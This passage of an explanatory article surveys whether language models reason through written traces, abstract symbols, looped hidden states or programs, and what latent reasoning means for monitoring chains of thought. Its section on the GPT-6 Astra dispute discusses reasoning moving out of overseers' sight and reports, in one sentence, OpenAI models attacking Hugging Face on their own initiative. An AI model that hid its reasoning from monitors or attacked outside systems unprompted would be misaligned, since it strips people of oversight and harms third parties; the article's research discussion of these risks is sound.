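The wording does have some effect, though. When the researchers had a model rewrite traces at greater length without changing the facts, operations or intermediate values, accuracy typically rose by 1 to 4 points, and by more if a stronger model did the rewriting. The ICML abstract of *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* gives one possible reason. In quiz questions, naming something in the trace raised the likelihood that the model would give it as the answer by a factor of more than 100,000, without making rival answers correspondingly less likely. Whether a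 wordy trace helps or hurts therefore depends on whether it happens to mention the right answer.

Wang and Reid say they have ruled out a purely length-based explanation, but that additional passes may still contribute something. The models in their rewriting experiments also had at most 32 billion parameters, while those that benefited from filler in Brauer and colleagues' tests had at least 480 billion.

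### A vocabulary without meanings

The cautious version of the view predicts that a model could reason in arbitrary symbols, provided that it can choose among them. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, gave models 64 new tokens that initially meant nothing and trained them to write up to 128 of these before answering:

1. The model sees a question, a worked solution in words, a string of new symbols and the answer. It can use the worked solution when processing the symbols but not when producing the answer, so anything useful in the solution has to pass through the symbols.
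2. The researchers take the worked solution away. The model now writes the symbols from the question alone and learns to answer from them.
3. After three rounds of these two steps, reinforcement learning rewards strings of symbols that lead to good answers.

For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the results were as follows. The token counts include the answer.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
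| Original model | 82.4 | 1,205 |
| Further training with traces in words | 92.6 | 1,671 |
| Further training with abstract symbols | 90.8 | 144 |
| Identical pause tokens | 78.6 | 142 |

The pause tokens are a form of filler, but the comparison with them is not quite fair because those models were not trained the same way. Varying the size of the vocabulary is a better control. With only one symbol to choose from, the abstract trace is little more than filler, and scores improved as the researchers increased the number of symbols from 1 to 64. The order of the symbols also matters, since shuffling them lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%. Shuffling the steps of a trace in words caused a similar drop.

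*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports a similar result in arithmetic, where removing everything except numbers and symbols from the working lowers accuracy only slightly. Replacing each intermediate number with a single trained token improved results on five-digit multiplication but hurt them on problems with larger numbers. Brauer and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models use the intermediate results they write, so that changing a number in the working changes the answer. The effect of such edits suggests that the content of a trace matters, but not that it has to be in words, since the numbers work nearly as well without sentences around them.

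Words did play a part in Ramji and colleagues' method, because the model learned to use the symbols from worked solutions. When the researchers skipped that stage and went straight to reinforcement learning, accuracy was 82.0%, slightly below where the model had started. They switched off the models' thinking mode, so the comparison leaves out the very long traces that such models usually write for hard problems. On the 2025 AIME, the version with symbols scored 24.4%, against 25.6% for the one trained on words. The symbol version's responses averaged 3,438 tokens, of which at most 128 were symbols, so it was evidently still working mostly in ordinary text.

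Nobody can read these traces yet. Ramji and colleagues write in a blog post about the work that they have no way to monitor the traces in terms a person would understand.

### What readability costs

If a model doesn't need readable words, then making it use them may hurt its performance. The reward that DeepSeek introduced to stop R1-Zero's language mixing is only a weak test of this, since a trace could earn the full reward and still make no sense. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the company also addressed the problem by fine-tuning the next model before reinforcement learning. The training data included R1-Zero's own traces, filtered and then corrected by human annotators.

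To find out whether rewarding consistent language hurt performance, the DeepSeek team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the reward. The reward kept the language of the traces consistent. Without it, they mixed languages more and more as training went on, even though the model had started from the same curated examples as R1. *DeepSeek-R1* reports similar mathematics scores for the two versions and slightly lower coding scores for the one with the reward.

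That drop in performance is small, but DeepSeek measured it on one fairly small model and for a weak kind of readability. Requiring every step to be valid might reduce performance more. In the maze experiments, success rose as valid traces became rarer, although nobody tested whether forcing the traces to stay valid would have lowered the model's success rate.

Language mixing is also weaker evidence for this view than it may seem. A model that switches between English and Chinese is still reasoning in words, and someone who knows both languages can follow its trace. Ramji and colleagues' symbols are closer to a private shorthand, but the researchers had to design a training method to produce them.

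### An experiment that could decide the matter

None of these studies compares words, symbols and filler on equal terms in a large model. Brauer and colleagues used large models, but on short problems. Wang and Reid made the filler as long as real reasoning, but supplied the text themselves and did not train the models to use it. Ramji and colleagues trained models to use meaningless symbols, but gave the filler version different training.

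A decisive experiment would give three copies of one large pretrained model the same amount of reinforcement learning on the same problems, which would require anywhere from a few dependent steps to thousands. Each copy would write the same number of tokens before answering, but one would write ordinary sentences, another would choose freely among meaningless symbols, and the third would produce only dots.

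The theory predicts that dots will fail on the longest chains. The experiment would show how early they fall behind, and whether that happens on problems people actually give to models. If the symbols kept up with the sentences at every length, the cautious version of the view would be right. If the sentences stayed ahead, the researchers would have to train the model further to see whether the gap closed, because pretraining gives a model a lot of practice with sentences and none with the new symbols. Only a lead that lasted through this training would show that the words themselves were helping.

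## The case for reasoning in hidden states

People who favour latent reasoning object to reducing a hidden state to one token at every step. They would feed the state itself from the top of the network back into the bottom, so the model would still get its extra serial steps without having to produce words.

### The bottleneck

A hidden state can hold far more information than a token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so each token carries at most log<sub>2</sub>(65,536) = 16 bits. A hidden state in this model consists of 5,280 16-bit numbers, which can hold 5,280 times as much.

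A model may not need all the room in a hidden state, though. To record the order of the five shuffled cups, it has to pick out one of 120 arrangements, which takes only 7 bits. Later passes can also still look up the rest of the hidden state. The bottleneck applies only to results that have to get from the last layers back to the first, and it matters most when such a result contains more information than a word can carry. Suppose a search has 1,000 candidates and any of them may still be open. Recording which ones are open takes up to 1,000 bits, or about 60 tokens, but a single hidden state could in principle hold the whole list.

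*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post from the research group Aether, gives both sides of this dispute. In favor of words, a vocabulary might divide the space of hidden states in the way that matters for thinking, so that the information lost in converting a state to a word is mostly unneeded. Separate symbols might also be easier to correct than continuous quantities, in which small errors can build up. The argument for hidden states is that it would be a strange coincidence if a code for human speech sounds were the best medium for a machine that computes with long lists of numbers.

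Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, add that most words in a reasoning trace serve only fluency, yet a model uses nearly as much computation on each of them as on a word that requires planning. They also cite brain-imaging studies in which the human language network stayed largely inactive during reasoning. This is weak evidence about machines, and people still write out long calculations.

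### Feeding the hidden state back

Hao and colleagues built a model without the bottleneck and called the method Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". In an ordinary model, let h<sub>t</sub> be the last hidden state at position t. The next token and the next input are

$$x_{t+1} \sim \text{softmax}(W h_t), \qquad \text{input}_{t+1} = e(x_{t+1})$$

Here W turns the hidden state into a score for every token, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and e looks up the embedding of the chosen token. Coconut skips all of this while the model is thinking:

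$$\text{input}_{t+1} = h_t$$

After a set number of these continuous thoughts, the model returns to words and writes its answer.

A model that has only ever received embeddings as input doesn't know what to do with a raw hidden state, so the researchers trained it in stages. For school mathematics problems, the stages were:

1. The model learns from questions with ordinary written solutions.
2. The researchers replace the first written step with two continuous thoughts and train the model to predict the words that remain.
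3. They do the same with the second step, and then the third.
4. They delete any words left in the solution, so the model has to go from six continuous thoughts straight to the answer.

The training scores only the remaining words, so the thoughts have to help the model predict those words but do not have to encode the deleted sentences.

Hao and colleagues used GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they wrote themselves, in which the model has to find a path through statements that link made-up categories such as "lempus" and "grimpus". These are the accuracies in percent:

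| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written trace | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Direct answer | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| Same stages, with identical pause tokens as the thoughts | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Same stages, with nothing in place of the steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |

People often cite the ProsQA result as proof that hidden states are better for planning. Hao and colleagues made the model switch back to words early to see the probabilities it gave to possible next steps. In one puzzle, after one hidden-state thought, the model spread its probability over several steps, with the highest, 0.33, on "lempus". After two thoughts, it put 0.87 on a category it could reach only through a different first step. A written trace has to name one path, but the model had apparently kept several open, as in a breadth-first search.

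However, models given pause tokens or nothing in place of continuous thoughts did almost as well on these puzzles, so nearly all of the gain came from the staged training. The researchers concluded that computing capacity may not have been the obstacle there. On GSM8K, the better test, continuous thoughts beat pause tokens by 10 points. They fell 9 points short of a written trace but used about a third as many tokens. When trained without written solutions, Coconut did no better than a model that answered directly.

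Coconut has also been hard to scale up. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced it in models no larger than 4 billion parameters. According to *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026), training becomes unstable as the number of latent steps grows, because the hidden states become too alike to carry distinct meanings. One remedy, SIM-CoT, adds a decoder during training that ties each latent step to a written one.

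LOTUS, a method from *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026), reasons in hidden states and is nearly as accurate as written reasoning on GSM8K. It scored 68.1%, compared with 68.4% for a written trace, and its reasoning took 141 milliseconds instead of 964. On a version of the test with harder numbers, it scored 16.3%, compared with 18.3%. These problems need only a few steps, so the results provide little evidence about the long chains of reasoning for which written traces matter most.

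### Running the same layers again

Coconut carries a hidden state from one position in the text to the next. Recurrent depth instead keeps the model at the same position and runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token. Geiping and colleagues divide the network into three parts: a prelude P, which reads the text; a core R, which repeats; and a coda C, which produces the probabilities for the next token. With r repetitions, the computation is

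$$\begin{aligned} e &= P(x) \\ s_0 &\sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I) \\ s_i &= R(e, s_{i-1}), \quad i = 1, \dots, r \\ p &= C(s_r) \end{aligned}$$

The state s starts as random noise, and each run of the core refines it. The core also receives e on every run, so it always has access to the question.

The published model has 3.5 billion parameters and 8 layers: 2 in the prelude, 4 in the core and 2 in the coda. With 32 repetitions of the core, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. During training, the researchers chose the number of repetitions at random, averaging 32, so that the model would work with different amounts of computation. To save memory, they used only the last 8 repetitions to calculate updates to the core.

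Training took three attempts. In the first run, the hidden states collapsed until the model predicted the same one for every token. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state fed back through the loop, so 32 repetitions were no better than one. The researchers changed the normalisation between layers and cut the learning rate to a tenth of the first run's peak, and the third run succeeded.

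The finished model scored 0% on GSM8K with one repetition and 35% with 32. On easy science questions, most of the improvement came within the first 8 repetitions, with scores of 57% at 4, 66% at 8 and 70% at 32. The GSM8K prompts contained worked solutions for the model to imitate, so the repetitions added to written steps rather than replacing them.

The model compares less well with ordinary models. OLMo-2-7B, an open model trained on 4 trillion tokens, scored 62% on the same test. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training their model on 0.8 trillion tokens took nearly as much computation as training a 32-billion-parameter transformer on the same number of tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens gives a rough measure of training computation, and by that measure the two models used about the same amount. The researchers had only one full-scale run, used an untested mix of data and had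 no time to lower the learning rate at the end, so a better-tuned model might have scored higher.

### What loops can do that text cannot, and the reverse

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025; published at ICML 2026) identifies where each method has an advantage. For example, (3 + 5) × (2 + 6) + (7 − 4) × (9 − 1) has seven operations, which a written trace takes one at a time. The four brackets do not depend on each other, so a loop can compute them all in its first round, the two products in its second and the total in its third. The number of steps a trace needs is proportional to the number of operations, while the number a loop needs is proportional to the calculation's depth, meaning how many stages must be done in order.

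For the cups, this means that about 10 loops could replace a thousand written lines, because a loop can merge the swaps in pairs. More generally, let TC<sup>k</sup> be the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth grows with the k-th power of log n. (TC<sup>0</sup>, the class that limits a single pass, is the case where depth does not grow.) Xu and Sato prove that

$$\mathsf{Loop}(\log^k n) = \mathsf{TC}^k, \qquad \mathsf{CoT}(\log^k n) \subseteq \mathsf{TC}^{k-1}$$

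and that the same holds for continuous thoughts as for loops. If the classes really differ, as most theorists believe, a model gets strictly more from a small number of hidden steps than from the same number of written ones.

The proof favors hidden states by allowing a different model for each input length, with hidden states that get wider as the input gets longer. Real models have a fixed width, so a hidden state can hold only so many intermediate results at once. Each pass through a loop also recomputes the whole text, which takes far more arithmetic than writing one token. Xu and Sato reply that modern chips do this parallel work so efficiently that the waiting time is comparable.

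They also trained small models on four tasks. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 8 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining a series of rearrangements | 0.8 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Deciding whether a route exists in a network | 95.8 | 99.0 | 81.0 | 100.0 |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.7 | 47.3 | 82.5 |
| Finding the fewest edits between two strings | 72.9 | 90.7 | 76.5 | 94.8 |

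On the first task, the models had to combine 64 elements. They failed with four loops and succeeded with six, the number of rounds needed to combine 64 elements by merging them in pairs.

Written traces have a different advantage, which is that they can use randomness. The software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a trace can contain the equivalent of coin tosses. A lock with 50 switches, for example, might open if switches 1 and 4 are on, or if 2, 7 and 9 are off, or under any of a long list of similar conditions. Counting exactly how many settings open it may take impossibly long, but a suitable method of random sampling gives a good estimate quickly. Xu and Sato prove that a written trace can use such methods on some problems that a latent reasoner can't solve in any polynomial number of steps, assuming those problems really require randomness.

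This limit follows from defining hidden steps as deterministic, and a designer could avoid it by feeding random numbers into the loop. Geiping and colleagues already start their loop from noise, although they want the model to reach the same result from any starting point.

### Looped models in 2026

Repeating layers adds no parameters but requires much more computation. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) points out that looping a model N times during pretraining multiplies the training computation by roughly N. A looped model should therefore have to beat an ordinary one trained with the same amount of computation, not only one with the same number of parameters.

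Some models that reason in hidden states outperform ordinary models by modest margins. In a study covered by The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory*, researchers from the Lamarr Institute, Fraunhofer IAIS and the University of Bonn compared a 12-layer model that could run each layer up to three times with an ordinary 36-layer model that used the same amount of computation. The looped model did 6.4% better on mathematics, but looping hardly helped with everyday knowledge, which a model has to store in its parameters and cannot work out by computing for longer. These models had only about 200 million parameters.

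*Scaling Looped MoE Language Models under Matched Budgets* (2026) reports the largest controlled comparison. Its looped models had 69 billion and 51 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens. They beat ordinary models with the same budgets by an average of 1.16 and 2.29 points across four benchmarks. The advantage is real but much smaller than the gain from letting a model write out its working on a mathematics test.

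Companies have begun to release looped models too. The Chinese company SenseTime published SenseNova Loop-9B-Preview in October 2026 and claims that it matches models with 27 billion parameters (IT之家, *商汤开源 SenseNova Loop-9B-Preview，宣称媲美 27B 参数大小模型*). In November, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Mini, which has 26.4 billion parameters and 24 layers. Each token goes once through the first 6 and last 6 layers and three times through the 12 in between, for an effective depth of 48. According to *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026), the company found that adding loops to a research version made its written traces shorter but left them readable. Both companies' claims rest on their own tests. Inkling still writes a trace, so its loops do some of the reasoning between tokens but don't replace the tokens.

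### Why most models still write

A long-standing objection to recurrence is that it makes training harder to parallelise. An ordinary transformer learns from every position in a text at once, because the whole text is known in advance. With Coconut, the input at one position depends on the result at the previous one, so Hao and colleagues needed n + 1 sequential passes to train on n continuous thoughts. *13 Arguments* describes this as a serious handicap in pretraining, where developers process trillions of tokens. But companies now use a growing share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, where it matters less because the model has to produce its attempts token by token anyway.

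Recurrent depth largely avoids this problem because each repetition of the core processes all positions together. Training stays parallel across the text, though each pass takes longer. But *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that every loop adds to the delay before each token, and that a standard implementation stores a separate set of past results for each loop, which multiplies the memory it needs. Geiping and colleagues found that their model could overwrite old results and keep only four sets without doing worse on a conversation benchmark.

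Another objection is that language may be a local optimum, a method from which every small step away makes things worse. Human writing gives models a head start at reasoning in words but not in hidden states. Models also have to produce language eventually, so a model that thought in very different concepts would have to translate them. Coconut's failure without written solutions supports this objection. Looped models weaken it, because they learn from ordinary text and can reason both in words and in hidden states. Their success so far suggests that work may move gradually into the loops rather than jump to a private language.

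Companies also have commercial reasons, apart from safety, to keep readable traces. Developers use them to find out why a model misread an instruction, to build filters against misuse and to produce training data. But *13 Arguments* argues that companies probably would not keep them for long if latent reasoning proved much more capable. Customers would have little influence over that decision, since the leading companies already withhold the raw text from them.

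### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

These arguments became urgent in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026) says that The Information described this use as limited, and that Astra's trace should remain readable.

Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues responded to the alarm by saying that the company had limited its use of looping so that the reasoning would stay legible. The company also denied that it was moving to "neuralese", a common name for long reasoning in hidden states. Pachocki has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and he promised more details of the architecture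 later. OpenAI had not said which layers repeat or how often. A week after the report, Raschka (2026) still referred to "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* and questioned whether looping has anything to do with hiding a chain of thought.

Pachocki's figure matters because a loop is no more opaque than the same number of extra layers. Oversight depends on how many steps a model can take before it has to write something down. In the earlier example, a 60-layer model had to pass its results through text at least three times during a calculation of 200 steps. A 120-layer model would have to do so only once. For a calculation of 10,000 steps, the minimum falls from 166 times to 83. Doubling the depth can therefore hide a short piece of reasoning almost completely, but a long one must still pass through text many times.

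This is far from neuralese as *13 Arguments* defines it. The post uses the word only for models that perform more than 10,000 heavy operations in sequence, such as matrix multiplications, without passing through readable text. Qwen3-235B, a deep open-weight model, performs about 470 in one pass, and a model twice as deep would still reach less than a tenth of the threshold.

Most of the critics are worried about what comes next. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, said he did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models. According to Infobae, he fears that OpenAI could now massively increase the recurrence and destroy the trace's value for monitoring. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt worries that scaling up the method could move all or nearly all of a model's reasoning out of sight, according to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği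 endişe yarattı*. Hidden reasoning is easier to scale up with loops than by adding layers. Geiping and colleagues trained their model with an average of 32 repetitions and tested it with 64, which took it from 132 effective layers to 260 with no new parameters. But the gains level off, so a developer would probably have to train a model specifically to benefit from much longer loops.

Others object to the precedent. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be breaking "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Several experts told Kahn that competitors might copy the technique and take it further. Mynet, citing The Information, says that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed it too. As an example of what could be lost, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed to July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked the company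 Hugging Face on their own initiative and reading their traces was one of the only ways for investigators to work out what had happened.

Pachocki agreed that monitoring might become harder, but attributed this to "reasons not contingent on architecture changes". His reply does not address the worry about precedent. OpenAI's limit on recurrence is one company's choice, and outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI keeps to it without knowing the architecture.

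### Whether ordinary models already reason this way

Wang's position paper makes a claim about all language models, including those with no loops that write long traces. He argues that researchers who want to understand reasoning should by default study the path that hidden states take, and treat the text as a partial view of it. He sets this against two rivals:

| Hypothesis | What mainly carries the reasoning | What should follow if it is right |
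|---|---|---|
| H1 | Hidden states | Changing them alters the answer even if the text is missing or unfaithful |
| H2 | The written text | Changing a written step has the strongest effect on the answer |
| H0 | Serial computation in any form | Equal amounts of computation help equally, whatever form they take |

Wang restricts H1 to hidden states that carry intermediate results or commitments relevant to the task. Without that restriction, H1 would be trivially true, since all networks compute with hidden states. He cites experiments in which researchers could tell from a model's hidden states whether its answer would be correct before it had finished writing its reasoning, which let them stop it early with little loss. In other experiments, researchers improved a model's reasoning by adjusting a few internal features, without asking it to write out its steps. It is hard to explain under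 H0 why those particular features matter, or under H2 how the answer can be settled before the written reasoning reaches it.

Wang concedes that many of these experiments did not hold the amount of computation constant. There is also direct counterevidence from He and colleagues, who replaced the finished traces of their small transformers with filler. Accuracy fell to chance, so the models needed the written results on that task. This result fits Wang's view only because he treats H1 as a default that can fail on particular tasks.

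He says H1 could be overturned by experiments that match computation and vary the text and the hidden states separately. It would be in doubt if these repeatedly showed that editing the text changes answers more than comparable edits to hidden states do, or that additional computation alone produces the gains he credits to hidden states. He also expects the text to matter more when a task requires the model to write out its steps, as when it writes a program for a solver to run. The solver receives only what the model wrote, so a wrong line gives a wrong result whatever the hidden states contained.

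## The case for reasoning through programs and tools

A looped model gets extra serial steps by running its own layers again. People who hold the fourth view would rather have ordinary software run those steps. Developers have tried this since 2022 with methods that leave anywhere from a lot of written reasoning to almost none beside the tool calls.

### From running commentary to a single result

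ReAct, short for "reason" and "act", leaves the most text. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, started from an agent that chooses each action from a set A, which might include searching Wikipedia for a name. They then added all possible text, L, to the set:

$$\hat{A} = A \cup \mathcal{L}$$

An action brings back a result or changes something outside the model. A thought, as the researchers call it, only adds to the text that the model reads before it acts again. A model answering a quiz question might write that it should find the director of a film first. It might then call the search tool, note that the page doesn't give a birthplace, and search again.

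The researchers tested this on PaLM-540B, a Google model, with a few handwritten examples in the prompt. HotpotQA questions need facts from at least two Wikipedia articles, and Fever asks whether the evidence supports a claim. These are the accuracies in percent:

| What the model could write | HotpotQA | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts only | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| Both | 27.4 | 60.9 |

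Combining thoughts with actions worked better than actions alone on both tests, but better than thoughts alone only on Fever. Yao and colleagues hand-sorted 50 wrong HotpotQA answers from thoughts alone and 50 from the combination. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures with thoughts alone and none with the combination. But the share of failures caused by reasoning errors rose from 16% to 47%, and a common error was repeating the same thought and action.

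*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that mixing thoughts with actions improved the results. In a text game about household tasks, it traces the model's success to how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task. That is a good reason to doubt some of the early results, but the format is still in use. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) describes a version for mathematics in which the model reasons, sends its work to Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses the errors to revise it. With 32 attempts per problem, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 6.5% of 200 problems when it had to write each proof in one go, and 54.5% when it could work with Lean.

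Another method replaces the worked solution with a program. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) gave a model questions such as how much money Olivia has left if she starts with $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The model wrote `money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost` and `money_left = money_initial - money_spent`, and a Python interpreter, rather than the model, ran the code to compute the answer, $8.

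Having an early OpenAI code model write programs instead of reasoning in words raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 65.6% to 72.0%. The gap grew when Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits, with written reasoning getting 23.1% right and programs 61.2%. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the model's written reasoning was almost the same with large numbers as with small ones, so the errors came mostly from arithmetic rather than from misreading the problem.

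Chen, Ma and colleagues independently developed nearly the same method in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (2022). Across eight datasets, reasoning through programs scored about 12 points higher on average than written reasoning. They point out that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time will get 50 in a row right less than 1% of the time. When their prompt contained no examples, the model sometimes reasoned in prose inside the program's comments, which begin with a # and are ignored by Python. They made the # token less likely so that more of the reasoning would go into the code.

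Gao and colleagues and *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* both found that the gain comes mainly from running the program rather than from writing in code, and the solver comparison by Sprague and colleagues is consistent with this. Words still matter to the model that writes the program, though. A Python program runs the same whether a variable is named `bagels` or `b`, but when Gao and colleagues replaced the meaningful names in their examples with single letters, accuracy fell from 71.8% to 59.0%. Adding comments that explained what each letter stood for raised it to 69.0%.

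Translating a question into symbols can leave even less prose. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) had the model turn a question into a chain of symbolic statements, which they passed to a deterministic solver, a program that always gives the same output for the same input. If Ana finished a race before Ben, and Ben before Cal, the model might write a < b and b < c, and the solver would work out that Cal came last. They report that this beat ordinary written reasoning on 9 of 10 benchmarks. Researchers still build such systems. In *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026), the model writes the facts and the query, and a solver does the inference.

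Programmatic tool calling goes furthest in moving reasoning into tools, because the model doesn't read the intermediate results. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives the example of finding who on a 20-person team exceeded their travel budget. Usually, the model requests each person's expenses separately, reads more than 2,000 entries and adds them up itself. With programmatic tool calling, it writes one Python script that fetches the expenses, adds them up and compares the totals with the limits. The model then receives only the names and totals of the two or three people who overspent. On complex research tasks, average token use fell from 43,588 to 27,297.

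The feature is now available on Anthropic's newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, but it doesn't suit every task. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* advises against it when each call depends on the model's reasoning about the previous result. On a customer-service benchmark where the model makes one or two calls at a time, using the feature left scores unchanged and raised costs by about 8%. A script can take over a series of steps only if the model can specify in advance what to do with each result. If the model has to read a customer's complaint before deciding what to look up next, it has to reason between calls instead.

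### The cups as a program

The puzzle of the five cups and eight swaps takes five lines of Python:

```python
cups = list("ABCDE")
swaps = [(1,2), (2,3), (3,5), (1,4), (2,5), (3,4), (1,5), (2,4)]
for i, j in swaps:
    cups[i-1], cups[j-1] = cups[j-1], cups[i-1]
print("".join(cups))
```

The fourth line exchanges two cups, and subtracts 1 because Python counts positions from 0. The program prints CEBAD, the arrangement that the written trace reached in its last line. The two records contain different things:

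| | Written trace | Program and output |
|---|---|---|
| The swaps as the model read them | One at the start of each line | All in the list `swaps` |
| The rule for making a swap | Not stated; a reader infers it from how the lines change | The fourth line |
| The arrangement after each swap | All eight | None, unless the program prints them |
| Extra writing for a thousand swaps | A thousand arrangements | A longer list, with the same loop |
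| Possible slips along the way | The model can get any line wrong | Python makes every swap as written |
| How to check the working | Compare each line with the one before | Run the program again |

If the swaps were in a file, the program could read them directly, and the model would never need to see them. The intermediate arrangements would exist only briefly in the computer's memory, not in the text or the model's hidden states. It makes little sense to ask whether the model did those steps in words or in hidden states, because the program did them.

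### A record that produces the answer

The main argument for this view, apart from accuracy, concerns the link between the record and the answer. Let x be the question, t the trace or program, and y the answer. With a written trace, the model M computes the answer from both the question and the trace. With a program, the interpreter I computes it from the program alone:

$$\text{written trace: } y \sim M(x, t) \qquad\qquad \text{program: } y = I(t)$$

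A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can ignore what it wrote, and Valmeekam and colleagues' maze models often found a correct path after an invalid trace. When running a program produces the answer, the answer depends only on what is in the program, and anyone can change a line and see exactly what difference it makes. Lyu and colleagues therefore claim that their method guarantees a faithful explanation of the answer. Wang thinks that reasoning happens mainly in hidden states, but calls such records "causally binding" and considers them the most serious evidence for the opposing view that visible text can carry the reasoning.

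Someone who doesn't trust the model can also test a program by rerunning it. The cup program gives CEBAD every time, on any computer with Python. A written trace can't be tested this way, because asking the model again may produce a different trace, and even an identical one would not show that the model used it. If a program takes in outside data, a rerun also needs the data as they were at the time, since a sales database may have changed by the next day. Programmatic tool calling makes those data easy to keep. Anthropic explains that every call the script makes to a developer's own tools, and every result, goes through the developer's application, even though the model doesn't read the results.

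The binding is weaker in most current agents than in the early experiments. Gao and colleagues took whatever the interpreter printed as the answer. An agent usually sends the output back to the model, which then writes a reply:

$$y \sim M(x, t, I(t))$$

Chen and colleagues already did this for some questions. In one, the program calculates that two trains will meet after 2.05 hours, and the model has to convert this into a time of day. It can make a mistake in the conversion, or even ignore the result. Although the program still determines its own output exactly, it no longer determines what the user reads. This problem doesn't arise when the user wants the program or proof itself. For example, a mathematician who wants a formal proof can check it in Lean without relying on the model's account of it.

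### What the model still decides

Someone has to write the program, and here that is the model. It decides what the question means, which numbers matter and which method to use, and these decisions take place in its hidden states and whatever text it writes beforehand. An extreme case would be a model that somehow worked out the cups internally and then wrote this:

```python
print("CEBAD")
```

The record now determines the answer, and anyone can rerun it, but it contains none of the reasoning. More realistic programs fall somewhere between this line and the full loop. Rerunning a program doesn't show where it falls, so someone has to read the code.

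An interpreter does catch some mistakes. If the model didn't subtract 1 from the positions, the third swap would refer to a position that doesn't exist, and Python would stop with an error. But if the model misread the third swap as 3 and 4 instead of 3 and 5, the program would run without an error and print the wrong order, CDBEA, every time. Similarly, if the program for the shop owner's sales average left out the condition `r.amount > 0`, it would still run, but it would include the refunds.

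Mistakes like this made up nearly all the failures that Chen and colleagues examined. They reviewed 198 answers marked wrong on questions about tables and text from financial reports. In 47% of cases, the program used the wrong values, for instance because the model had taken a figure from the wrong place. In 33% it set up the wrong calculation, and in 15% it did both. Python did the arithmetic correctly in all these cases, but the programs did not fit the questions. The researchers thought the remaining 5% of answers were actually correct.

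*Logic-LM* (2023), which uses solvers for logic puzzles, claims faithful reasoning only if the model has formulated the problem correctly. According to the survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), small translation errors can badly affect the result, and some problems lose necessary information when a model turns them into symbols. For example, translating "Ana finished just before Ben" as a < b leaves out "just", so a later question about the gap between them may have no answer. One remedy is to generate several translations, solve each one and take the most common answer, which should help with random errors but not with a misreading that most of the translations share.

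Even in formal mathematics, which has the best checkers, someone still has to confirm that the theorem proved is the one the mathematician asked about. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem as stated. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) notes that compiling a statement does not show whether it correctly expresses the original problem.

### What fits into a token budget

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, offer a theoretical argument that tools let a model reach solutions it otherwise could not. They begin with an earlier result, nicknamed the "invisible leash", on which reinforcement learning can make a model's existing outputs more or less likely but cannot add new ones. Language models give some tiny probability to almost any text, so Lin and Xu count only outputs with a probability of at least ε:

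$$\text{supp}_\varepsilon(p) = \{\, y : p(y \mid x) \ge \varepsilon \,\}$$

They prove that for some problems and some ε, this set is strictly larger with a tool than without one. The set with the tool includes everything in the other, because a model can always choose not to use the tool. To show that it contains more, they suppose that a solution must include the output of a random oracle, an imaginary black box that assigns a random string of m bits to each input. A model with access to the oracle can look the string up. One without access has to guess, so its probability of producing the solution y* is

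$$q_{\text{text}}(y^* \mid x) = p_{\text{tool}}(y^* \mid x) \cdot 2^{-m}$$

With 256 bits, the last factor is about 10<sup>−77</sup>.

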